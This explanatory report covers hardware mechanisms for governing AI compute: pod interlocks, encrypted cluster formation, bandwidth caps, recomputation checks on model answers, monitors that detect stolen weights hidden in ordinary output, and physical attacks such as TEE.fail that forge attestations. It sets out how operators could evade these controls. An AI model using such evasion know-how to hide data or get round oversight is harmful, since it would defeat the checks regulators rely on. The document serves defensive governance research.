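A monitoring device outside the accelerator could also try to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, perhaps from a spare slot in the server. Petrie and Aarne warn that the request would pass through several components, and a skilled attacker might alter any of them to return false data. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects a model from the operator, also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory directly, so it would have blocked the monitor too.

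For inference, these problems add to the reasons given earlier for putting the secure processor at the edge of the pod. Petrie and colleagues allow for a single guarantee processor to manage several chips in one enclosure, and a pod-level design extends this idea to the whole rack.

### The interlock

An ordinary interlock prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when the door opens. The interlock in the 2024 flexHEG memo applied only to instructions, and Petrie and Aarne extended it to data as well in 2025. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through a buffer, a short-term store that the guarantee processor can read before it forwards or withholds the data.

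With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the accelerators. If the manufacturer has hidden a malicious circuit in a chip, or the operator has replaced its firmware, the chip might run a forbidden model. But the output is useless until it leaves the enclosure, and it can leave only through the interlock. The designers also don't need to know much about how the accelerator works, so they can adapt the interlock to a new brand more quickly.

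An interlock around a whole pod would have to cover every connection, including the front-end, back-end and management networks. Replacing only the back-end network cards would leave customers' prompts and answers unguarded. Operators could also carry data out on a removable drive, or transmit it through radio emissions or the power supply, so the interlock depends on the enclosure around it.

Encryption can also prevent the interlock from reading traffic. Customers normally reach an AI service over an encrypted connection, and if that connection ends at a host CPU inside the pod, the interlock has to decrypt the traffic itself or get the text from a component it can trust. Petrie and Aarne would prefer the guarantee processor to control the encryption circuits directly, but they also describe a version that is easier to build, in which other hardware does the encryption and the processor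 only reads the buffer.

Even a perfect interlock can't verify everything that happens behind it. Blocking the output makes a forbidden computation useless, but the accelerators may keep running. An operator could also hide data in permitted answers, for example through the choice between two equally good words. If a pod sends out 200 kilobytes of text a second and a tenth of that is hidden data, leaking DeepSeek V3's 671 gigabytes of weights would take about 388 days, while leaking a password would take less than a second.

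The interlock also does not control accelerators that the owner has removed from the pod, unless each has its own lock, such as Petrie's security blocks. Because the interlock handles live traffic, its makers have to upgrade it as networks get faster. Petrie and Aarne add that the largest cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

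Many services need several pods to work together. For example, pod A might read prompts and pass its intermediate results to pod B, which writes the answers. The interlocks must let this traffic through without letting the operator connect any other machines. Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this, which they call encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares a network graph, a list of which devices will send data to which others. Here, the list contains one connection, from A to B.
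2. Each interlock reads the graph and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table that it stores locally or from an outside authority. If it uses the authority, it asks for permission at the same time and receives a signed approval, which can include limits on time or bandwidth.
4. Each interlock generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt its outgoing data.
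5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them. Interlock A thus sends its session key to B in a form that only B can decrypt.
6. Interlock B decrypts the session key with its private key. It may also check that B has approval to communicate with A.
7. Interlock B loads the session key into the circuits that decrypt its incoming data, and the pods can start work.

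If the operator now moves the cable from pod B to pod C, C receives data that it can't decrypt. If C sends data to B, B rejects it because the data lacks a valid authentication code. The approved list of keys therefore determines which pods can communicate, even though the operator controls the cables.

An authority could use this to limit the size of a group, for example by approving up to ten pods (720 accelerators) for one service and refusing an eleventh. Kulp and colleagues at RAND had proposed a similar scheme called "Fixed Set", which Petrie and Aarne cite as a way to limit the number of GPUs in a training run. The local table of keys provides encryption without requiring permission, so a rule about group size would need either the outside authority or a limit built into the interlocks.

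The protocol uses one session key per sender because AI systems often send the same data to many recipients, but this means each recipient holds the keys of all the devices that send data to it. In a group of 1,000 devices that all communicate with one another, an attacker who broke into one could read the traffic of the other 999 and impersonate them. A separate key for each pair would prevent this, but the group would need 499,500 keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their earlier traffic with their private keys, which would expose an impostor but not keep the data secret.

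Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data they carry, such as adding up partial results. They can't do this with encrypted data, so each such switch would need its own guarantee processor and a place in the declared graph.

### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 75 operations per byte assumes AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and detects changes to it. The encryption applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they approximate as 50 per byte, and detecting changes takes about 25 more. The table adds two slower streams of data to the earlier figures for an H100.

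| Traffic | Rate | Share of one H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 TB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| Network card | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |
| All text into and out of a pod | 4.2 MB/s | 0.00002% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory rate, but their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second. The last row applies their method to the earlier example of a pod that writes 50,000 tokens a second and reads twenty times as many. The overhead of encrypting that text is negligible for the 72 accelerators together.

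Which traffic the operator has to encrypt depends on what the enclosure surrounds. If it surrounds only the chip and its memory, NVLink traffic leaves the protected area and needs encryption. If it surrounds the whole pod, both memory and NVLink traffic stay inside, and an operator who trusts the enclosure could leave them unencrypted.

Encryption need not cause much delay either. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data, and a dedicated circuit can prepare this stream before the data arrives. The authentication code, which detects changes to the data, can follow a moment later. The method also uses a number that must never repeat with the same key, because a single repetition could let an attacker work out the key.

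An interlock without enough encryption capacity could protect a random sample of blocks against changes while leaving all the data readable. If it effectively checks one block in a hundred, an attacker has a 99% chance of altering one block undetected, but a 0.7% chance of altering 500 blocks undetected.

### Limiting traffic between pods

Because inference needs little outside traffic, a cap on data leaving the pod might allow a chatbot to run while preventing a large training run across many pods. Petrie and Aarne mention bandwidth limits only as an option in the approval step, so how effective such a cap would be is worth examining.

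The cap has to cover customer traffic as well as declared connections between pods. Otherwise, an operator could disguise one pod as a customer of another and send training data between them through the chat service. The cap also has to apply to each pod's total traffic, or the operator could spread the data over many connections.

Suppose each pod normally sends out 200 kilobytes of text a second, and the interlock allows up to one megabyte a second to leave room for busy periods. The operator wants to use many pods to train a model with 671 billion weights. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 10.7 terabytes in this case. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so each rack could hold its own copy of the model.

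In ordinary training, each pod processes different text and works out how the weights should change. The pods average these changes, update their copies and start the next step. At two bytes per weight, each pod has to send out

671 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB

at every step. Through the rack's full network capacity of 14.4 terabytes a second, this takes about a tenth of a second. Under the cap, it takes 15.5 days. A run of 10,000 steps would need 425 years for communication alone, so the cap completely rules out ordinary training across pods.

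But researchers have developed training methods for computers with slow connections. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, for example, each group of accelerators trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Operators can also compress the changes by storing each number less precisely. The table shows how this changes the cap, again assuming 10,000 steps at one megabyte a second.

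| Training method | Data per exchange | Number of exchanges | Time for all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion weights, exchange at every step | 1,342 GB | 10,000 | 425 years |
| 671 billion weights, exchange every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 20 | 311 days |
| The same, compressed to half a byte per weight | 336 GB | 20 | 78 days |
| 10 billion weights, every 500 steps, compressed | 5 GB | 20 | 28 hours |

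Together, rarer exchanges and compression cut the communication time from 425 years to 78 days. This excludes the training time itself and any loss of quality from the pods working apart for so long. Lowering the cap to the pod's normal 200 kilobytes a second would raise the 78 days to 388, but would leave the pod no spare capacity for busy periods. Even that cap would add less than six days for a model with 10 billion weights. A cap is therefore a serious obstacle to training very large models across pods but a weak one for smaller models, and improvements in low-communication training will weaken it further.

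The interlock could also delay data passing between pods. Petrie and Aarne suggest that even a few seconds' delay might meaningfully slow an operator who combines machines without permission. This would work if one copy of a model were spread over several pods, because they would have to exchange partial results many times in each training step. If each pod has its own copy and the pods exchange data once per step, a ten-second delay adds only 28 hours to a run of 10,000 steps. If they exchange data only 20 times in the whole run, it adds 200 seconds.

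Incoming data also needs a limit, or operators could send updated weights into the pod. But the pod has to load a model before it can serve anyone, and loading 671 gigabytes at four megabytes a second would take almost two days. The interlock could exempt files whose hashes are on an approved list.

A cap has no effect on training inside one pod. At the H100's peak speed and 40% efficiency, a pod of 72 accelerators would take more than five years to reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and newer chips would take less time. But adjusting an existing model, for instance to remove its safeguards, takes far less computation and could easily be done in one pod. Enforcing a rule that permits inference but forbids all training would require some check on what happens inside the pod.

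The cap also allows another data center to use a pod's answers to train a model that imitates the pod's own. At 50,000 tokens a second, one pod produces 4.3 billion tokens a day. That traffic is ordinary inference output, so no bandwidth limit could block it without also blocking customers.

### Prototypes so far

The flexHEG memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April of that year, Petrie and Aarne reported that a prototype existed that measures the accelerator's power consumption in fine detail. Such a device can be added from outside, and its readings are hard to fake without physically changing the machine. Power measurements may help to distinguish types of work and can expose false claims about how busy a chip has been, but they don't reveal prompts or answers. A device that only measures power also cannot stop anything, so this prototype tests one source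 of evidence but not the interlock.

Another team is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would check policies locally. According to its profile on PL Network, an online directory, the team has philanthropic seed funding and has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. A workshop demonstration is some evidence that the parts can work together, but weak evidence that they would resist attack or keep up with a data center's traffic.

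The funding proposals give a better idea of how much work remains. IFP, a Washington think tank, called for a three-year program of about $30 million, with an interlock among the main components. The program would aim for a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting, and industry would then finish development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the component projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including 10 to 40 for designing the guarantee processor. They expect deployment within two to four years if the result fits easily into existing machines; otherwise, it has to wait for the accelerator companies.

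Parts of the design are already commercial products, such as Amazon's network cards and the encrypted links in Nvidia's Rubin rack. These products serve the cloud company or the model's owner, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia designed them to enforce a regulator's rules against the operator.

### The case against a shared trusted chip

Some researchers who work on verification between rival states think it is a mistake to search for a processor everyone can trust. They point out that specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, without adding any circuits, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. On this view, publishing the guarantee processor's design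 would not be enough, because nobody could prove that a particular chip matched it.

Their alternative keeps existing accelerators and monitors them from outside, with each side trusting only its own equipment. A passive splitter, an optical component with no electronics, copies the light in the cable that connects the pod to the outside. The copy goes to the inspecting state's tap, a simple device that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. The operator keeps the original data and uses a second splitter on the tap's output to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

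Later, the inspecting state selects some of the hashes at random. The operator enters the matching data into an isolated group of on-site computers, some from each side. Both sides' machines examine the data, and their results must agree before anything is disclosed. Both sides need to inspect only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which are much easier to inspect than a processor.

Proponents want to install such a system in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. They would group accelerators into pods of up to a few hundred and monitor the links at each pod's edge, close to where an interlock would sit best. Both approaches fail if the operator has a hidden connection. The outside system also needs cameras or guards around the clock. It exists only as a working draft with unsolved problems, such as how to repeat a model's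 computation exactly.

The main difference is that taps verify compliance but do not enforce it. They can deter an operator who wants to stay hidden, but they can't stop a state that openly breaks the agreement or recall a dangerous answer that has already reached a user. For an agreement that relies on audits and penalties, the case against a shared chip is strong. A domestic regulator has less need for taps, because it can choose a supplier it trusts and the operator has to accept that choice.

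Enforcement between rivals might still be possible without a shared chip if each side placed its own interlock on the same cable, one after the other. Data would leave the pod only if both devices let it through, so one rigged interlock could not let a violation through by itself. The operator's interlock would be the outer one, so it could check that the other side's device was not adding secret messages to the traffic. However, either side could shut down the pod whenever it wanted.

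## How a rule on inference is checked

An interlock can stop any data at the edge of a pod, but the rule-setter first has to turn the rule into a test that a processor can run. Some of these tests compare two numbers and give the same result every time. Others estimate what a text means and will sometimes be wrong.

| Rule | Test | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved weights | Compare the model's hash with a list | Exact |
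| Required filter | Check an attestation of the serving program | Exact about which program loaded |
| Volume | Count tokens or operations | Exact for tokens, often approximate for operations |
| Permitted user | Check a signed credential | Exact about the key, not the person |
| Forbidden content | Run a classifier on the text | A judgment, with errors in both directions |

### From rules to tests

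The secure processor can check that a model's weights are approved by hashing the model file as it enters the pod, before the operator cuts it into slices, and comparing the hash with a list of approved ones. Even harmless changes alter the hash, so a version that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory needs its own entry on the list. The hash covers only the file as it entered, so if software in the pod can alter the weights later, someone has to hash them again or check the model's answers.

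Attestation can confirm which filter loaded, but a filter that misses half of all dangerous answers passes the same test as a perfect one.

Counting the tokens that leave a pod is easy, but it can miss most of the computation. Many models generate long reasoning before they answer, and an operator may keep that reasoning inside the pod. If a model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and sends the customer a 200-token answer, a meter at the pod's edge counts only 200 tokens. Checking a rule about computation therefore requires counting operations.

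When several accelerators work together, it is easy to count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an accelerator that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each device kept only a running total, the first would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 reported to it and get 5,000, when the correct total is 3,000. In their design, each interlock keeps a separate entry for every accelerator that contributed. It attaches this list to the data it sends, and when it receives a list, it keeps the higher figure for each entry. Even for a million accelerators, the list takes only about 30 megabytes. The accuracy of the count still depends on the local measurements, which might come from performance counters or be estimated from power use.

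For rules about users, the customer's software can sign each request with a private key, and the pod can check the signature and the expiry date. A valid signature shows that someone had the key. That person may have stolen or borrowed it, or may be working for someone else.

Forbidden content is the hardest to test for. A classifier, often itself a language model, scores each prompt or answer, and someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks it. Suppose a pod writes 50,000 tokens a second in answers of 3,000 tokens, or 1.44 million answers a day. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would catch about 14 harmful requests a day and block about 14,400 harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, but the imbalance is typical of searches for something rare. A stricter threshold catches more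 harmful requests but makes the imbalance worse.

### Four ways to examine a workload

Some rules, such as one that permits inference but not training, apply to a whole workload rather than a single file or answer. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check such rules.

The simplest approach is to keep detailed logs for human auditors. The hardware copies the accelerators' memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy. At the audit, the developer has to produce the matching copies, along with the code and input data that explain how the memory changed from one to the next. This reveals more than the other approaches do, potentially including weights and customers' prompts. It also takes skilled engineers a lot of time, and they may miss a workload designed to mislead them. To protect secrets, the operator could keep the logs locked away, like an aircraft's black box, unless there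 is an incident, or regulators could wait to inspect them until the information is out of date.

Automatic scanning reveals much less and requires no changes from the developer. Software on site measures clock cycles, power use, memory use and the traffic between accelerators, and estimates what kind of work produced them. It can flag permitted work or miss forbidden work. A developer whose permitted work triggers an alarm may not want to reveal that work to clear the alarm, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless workload. A cheater who doesn't mind getting caught can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. This is riskier for a cheater who wants to stay hidden, because auditors can later run better classifiers on the old logs.

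With a declared compute graph, the developer lists every operation and data transfer, and the secure processor checks the list against what the accelerators do. It can repeat a random part of each calculation and compare the results. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance only if the steps don't depend on the data. A model like DeepSeek's selects sub-networks for each token, so the developer has to declare its operations as they run. The details can stay with the secure processor, so auditors may learn only whether the work complied. Errors can come from badly timed checks or from hidden accelerator settings that change a result.

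The declarations can also become very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator starts ten kernels (small programs) per second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. A pod of 72 accelerators would then add 62 gigabytes to its record every day. Ten per second is probably too low for inference, since software normally runs at least one kernel per layer for every token the model generates. But inference repeats the same few kernels, so the record should compress well.

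Finally, the hardware could accept work only through an approved software framework with a limited set of functions. A framework for inference could leave out the functions that update weights. This approach causes few false alarms and reveals little beyond the settings developers enter. But developers have to work within the framework's limits, and a bug in it could let forbidden work through. Adapting a popular tool such as PyTorch would be quicker than writing a new one, although its programmers didn't write it to resist attack.

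The framework approach is probably best suited to inference, because operators tend to run the same serving software all day, whereas researchers training new models constantly change their code. Attestation can also confirm that the program is an approved framework before the key service releases a model's key.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

Attestation identifies the program that loaded at startup, but an attacker might take control of that program afterwards. Recomputation checks the model's answers. A trusted machine receives a logged prompt and answer, runs the declared model again and compares the results. This is faster than generating the answer because the machine can process the whole text at once instead of writing it one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

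Checking is difficult because two honest runs can differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order in an accelerator depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which an unchanged model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

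*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model and allows a margin of error. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, which rounding affects less than smaller values. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

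In tests with several types of GPU and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents out of 128. Secretly adding to the prompt an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 mismatches, and swapping the model produced nearly 128. *TOPLOC* made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes, such as light retraining or a minor edit to the prompt, to be much harder to detect.

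A project that trained a model on many contributors' computers has used this method. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The project rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work. Contributors didn't know which batches it would check, so they had a reason to do all of them honestly.

But *TOPLOC* shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An operator could have a cheaper model write the answer and use the declared model only to compute the records. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters for a rule about approved weights because the answer could come from unapproved ones.

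Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by checking the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>. Common serving software then adds random noise *g*<sub>i</sub>, scaled by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>

The noise comes from a starting number called the seed. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise and should pick the same token. If the operator's token is different, the verifier measures how far that token's total falls below the total of the verifier's own pick. A rounding difference usually produces a small gap, while a token from another model can produce a large one.

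The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens per setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method detected a model with its weights cut from 16 bits to 4 almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing intermediate results less precisely, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Detection was less reliable when the operator and the verifier used different GPUs. With one of the models, the basic method could reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 only when the hardware matched. A regulator would therefore benefit from owning some of the same types of GPU as the operators it checks.

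None of these comparisons covers a safety filter that runs outside the model. If an operator disables the filter, the model still produces the tokens that the verifier expects, so the verifier also has to rerun the filter and confirm that it would have allowed the answer.

### Detecting stolen weights in ordinary answers

The same method can detect someone hiding data in a pod's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls the inference server completely. A separate gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server reruns a secret random sample. The attacker can then hide data only in the small differences that honest runs also produce.

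For a model with 30 billion weights, they calculate that these differences let an attacker send less than 0.5% of the information that could otherwise be sent, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. For the pod in the earlier examples, which sends out 200 kilobytes of text a second, 0.5% is one kilobyte a second. At that rate, DeepSeek V3's 671 gigabytes of weights would take 21 years to leak, but a 32-byte encryption key would take a fraction of a second.

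The false-alarm rate is unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10<sup>-2</sup>, or 1%, in their abstract and as 10<sup>-2</sup>%, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. The difference is important because their rule classifies single tokens. If a verifier reran 1% of the example pod's answers, it would check 43 million tokens a day and raise about 4,300 false alarms at a rate of 0.01%, or 432,000 at 1%. Even the lower figure is too many for a security team to investigate one by one.

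*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from many answers. A single mismatched token is weak evidence, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a factor that is above 1 if the answer contains a suspicious kind of mismatch and below 1 if it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

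The factors are set so that the score does not grow on average when the server is honest. The chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is then at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. The monitor estimates normal behavior from a sample of honest answers, and this estimate has another 0.5% chance of being wrong, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay like those in the sample.

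The team tested four models on simulated streams of 250 answers, and no honest stream set off an alarm. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every leak, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. With one model, the monitor detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token, but with another it detected none at 0.030. At 50,000 tokens a second, 0.030 bits per token is about 190 bytes a second, so leaking DeepSeek V3's weights would take more than a century.

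For comparison, the team also used Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, raising an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. At least 98% of honest streams caused an alarm, while leaks by an attacker without the seed caused none. Rinberg and colleagues had left each operator to decide how to combine results from many tokens, so this is evidence only against the simplest way of using their classifier.

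### Removing the noise, or checking less

These margins of error would be unnecessary if the verifier could reproduce a run exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that this is possible on Nvidia hardware without slowing the model down, as long as the software avoids operations whose order varies by chance. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights and how many requests the chip was processing together. Some newer software, including DeepSeek-V4's, gives the same result regardless of that number. With exact reruns, any mismatch would be evidence of a violation or a fault, and an attacker could no longer hide data among rounding differences.

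Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services mix different chips and software. A rule-setter could instead make exact reproducibility a condition of the license. That requirement would be much easier to impose on a pod that runs one approved serving program than on the whole industry.

A verifier can also rerun only part of a request. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the operator records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside a TEE. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values with a tree of hashes, so that it can't change them later, and then reveals a few that the verifier selects at random. These methods reduce the work per check, but a smaller check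 may miss a small change.

### How many requests to check

Suppose a verifier checks each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an operator breaks the rule in *k* requests. Each violation escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

At *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, if the verifier recognizes every violation it samples.

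| Violating requests | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so checking a large service takes a relatively small share of its computing power. If 1% of the example pod's 1.44 million daily answers broke the rule, there would be 300 violations in half an hour. Checking 1% of the answers would take about a third of a percent of the pod's computing power, or less, because reading is faster than writing. But sampling is nearly useless against a single dangerous answer. Stopping one requires a filter on every request, applied before the answer leaves the pod.

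If the verifier recognizes a sampled violation with probability *r*, then *pr* replaces *p* in the formula. With *r* at 50%, the chance of catching at least one of 300 violations falls from 95% to 78%, and it takes about 600 violations to get back to 95%. This assumes that recognition failures are independent. If a classifier consistently misses one kind of request, checking more requests of that kind won't help.

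The operator must also be unable to predict or influence the sample. Otherwise, it could follow the rule only on the requests that the verifier will check. The log has to be complete too, because nobody can sample a request that isn't in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses completeness with a system meant to show that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads. Others would have to check whether the declared workloads followed the rules. In a pod with an interlock, every request passes through the interlock, so it can keep the log and draw the sample.

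### Checking without reading everyone's prompts

A regulator that stored every prompt could check almost any rule, but it would also hold a record of millions of people's questions. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z suggests that preventing misuse may not require storing prompts. Regulators could instead require the hardware to attest that every request passes through the access controls, the safety filter and the audit log. This would let them confirm that the filter ran without seeing what anyone wrote.

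Apple, Google and WhatsApp already offer something similar: AI services that use TEEs to keep prompts hidden from the companies themselves. Before a user's device sends a prompt, it checks the server's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. An auditor would do nearly the same check, so Gloria Z hopes regulators can build on products that companies have commercial reasons to improve.

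The protection depends on what the approved program does with the data. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant inside a TEE on a rented server, while the assistant sends its prompts to another company's language model. That company receives the prompts even though the TEE works perfectly. A safety filter that sent suspicious prompts to an outside server for a second check would also undo the privacy of the whole system. To rule this out, someone again has to read the source code, which companies may not want to show because it contains trade secrets.

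Recomputation needs the full prompt and answer, but the verifying machine can also run inside a TEE, or stay in the operator's building, and report only whether each sample passed. If a sample fails, someone may have to read the text to find out why, so false alarms can reduce privacy as well as take up staff time.

In theory, zero-knowledge proofs would avoid even this. They prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, and they can keep the weights secret. Ong and colleagues cite a system that takes 986 seconds to generate the proof for one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

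### One request through a pod

For example, a regulator might require a pod that uses all three mechanisms to run only one approved model, with a safety filter, and to serve only registered businesses. The rule might also limit the pod to a billion generated tokens per license.

When the pod starts, the interlock compares the hash of the encrypted weights with its approved list. The processors attest that they have loaded the approved serving program, which includes the filter, and the key service releases the key to the weights. The authorizer sends a license for a billion tokens.

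A customer then asks for a short, polite email telling a client that the firm's bank details have changed and that the next invoice should be paid into the new account. The serving program confirms that the customer's credential is valid, and the filter gives the prompt a low danger score. The model writes a 150-token email, the filter passes that too, and the program sends the text to the interlock. The interlock logs a hash of the prompt and answer, subtracts 150 tokens from the license and releases the email. There is a 1% chance that a verifier later reruns the request. If it does, the tokens match and the filter gives the same scores.

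Each mechanism would have stopped something different. If the operator had removed the filter from the serving program, the key service would have withheld the key. If the operator had loaded an open model such as DeepSeek V3, which needs no key, the interlock would have rejected the file. If the operator had used up its billion tokens, the pod would have stopped until it got another license. If an attacker had taken over the serving program after startup, when the key was already in the pod, the reruns would probably have revealed the takeover once enough answers had been altered, and the authorizer could then have refused the next license.

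But the customer is a fraudster who registered a real company and plans to send the email in another firm's name, so that the client pays the invoice into the fraudster's account. The tests all gave correct results, because the model, the filter, the count and the credential were in order. Honest firms send the same email every day, so a filter sensitive enough to block it would block them too.

A user can also divide a harmful project into questions that are harmless on their own. To detect this, the serving program would have to store each customer's past requests and evaluate them together. It could do this inside a TEE, but it would then hold the kind of record that process-level checks were meant to avoid. The user could still spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

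## Protecting the hardware from physical tampering

Interlocks, key services and license checks work only if the hardware behaves as designed, but hardware subject to usage rules is usually in the adversary's own building. An owner with the right tools might extract a signing key and forge attestations, disable the circuit that keeps an unlicensed chip from running, or run a cable around the interlock. The trusted execution environments (TEEs) on sale in 2025 offered little protection against such an owner.

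### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

In September 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced the Battering RAM attack. A month later, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced another attack, TEE.fail, described in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Both attacks require physical access to the server and broke the protection of current products with cheap equipment.

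| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intel products | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| AMD products | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP |
| Nvidia products | None reported | Confidential computing on the H100, H200, B100 and B200 |
| Reported cost of equipment | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 |

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are technologies for isolating a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack was not yet on the market, so neither team could test it.

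Both attacks threaten the keys that sign attestations for Intel's SGX. TEE.fail matters more for usage rules because the keys it extracts also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs, where large models run. An operator with such a key could run a model outside the TEE, without its filter, and still send the key service a report that the approved software was in place. The service would then release the weights to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail demonstrated the central step, running AI work on GPUs with no TEE protection while the customer received a valid attestation. Rerunning a sample of requests might still expose a missing filter, but it wouldn't show that the operator had copied the weights.

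The chipmakers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope. In response to Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional protection in its newer server processors and added that anyone who relies on a platform should understand how well its owner protects it physically. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no fix for Battering RAM. AMD is not entirely consistent, though. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware updates, released in December 2025, for a different flaw that also requires physical access and is also out of scope.

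Nvidia replied that physical controls, in addition to TEEs, reduce the risk to its GPUs, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a report by Goodin (2025) for the news site Ars Technica. Intel told Goodin that complete protection would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines.

Those exclusions are easy to miss. Goodin found Nvidia claiming elsewhere that its TEE protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and counted more than a dozen other organizations that gave confusing or wrong assurances. A regulator who read only the marketing could easily have based a rule on protection that the chipmakers exclude in their technical documents.

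The quickest remedy is to accept attestations only from machines in trusted locations. Secret Network, a blockchain service that relied on SGX, responded to a related attack by admitting only machines run by operators on a list of known operators. TEE.fail proposes adding a location check to attestation. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users currently cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

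Physical security at a data center helps a developer who rents machines from a careful cloud company, but it does much less for a regulator whose adversary is the cloud company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting the most valuable models, has the same limit. It calls for radio-shielded rack enclosures, entrances that admit one person at a time, and accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks them. The shielding and entrances keep outsiders away from a developer's weights, but when the developer is the one who might break a rule, the adversary controls those protections. The hardware's casing then has to keep its own owner out, or at least reveal that the owner has opened it.

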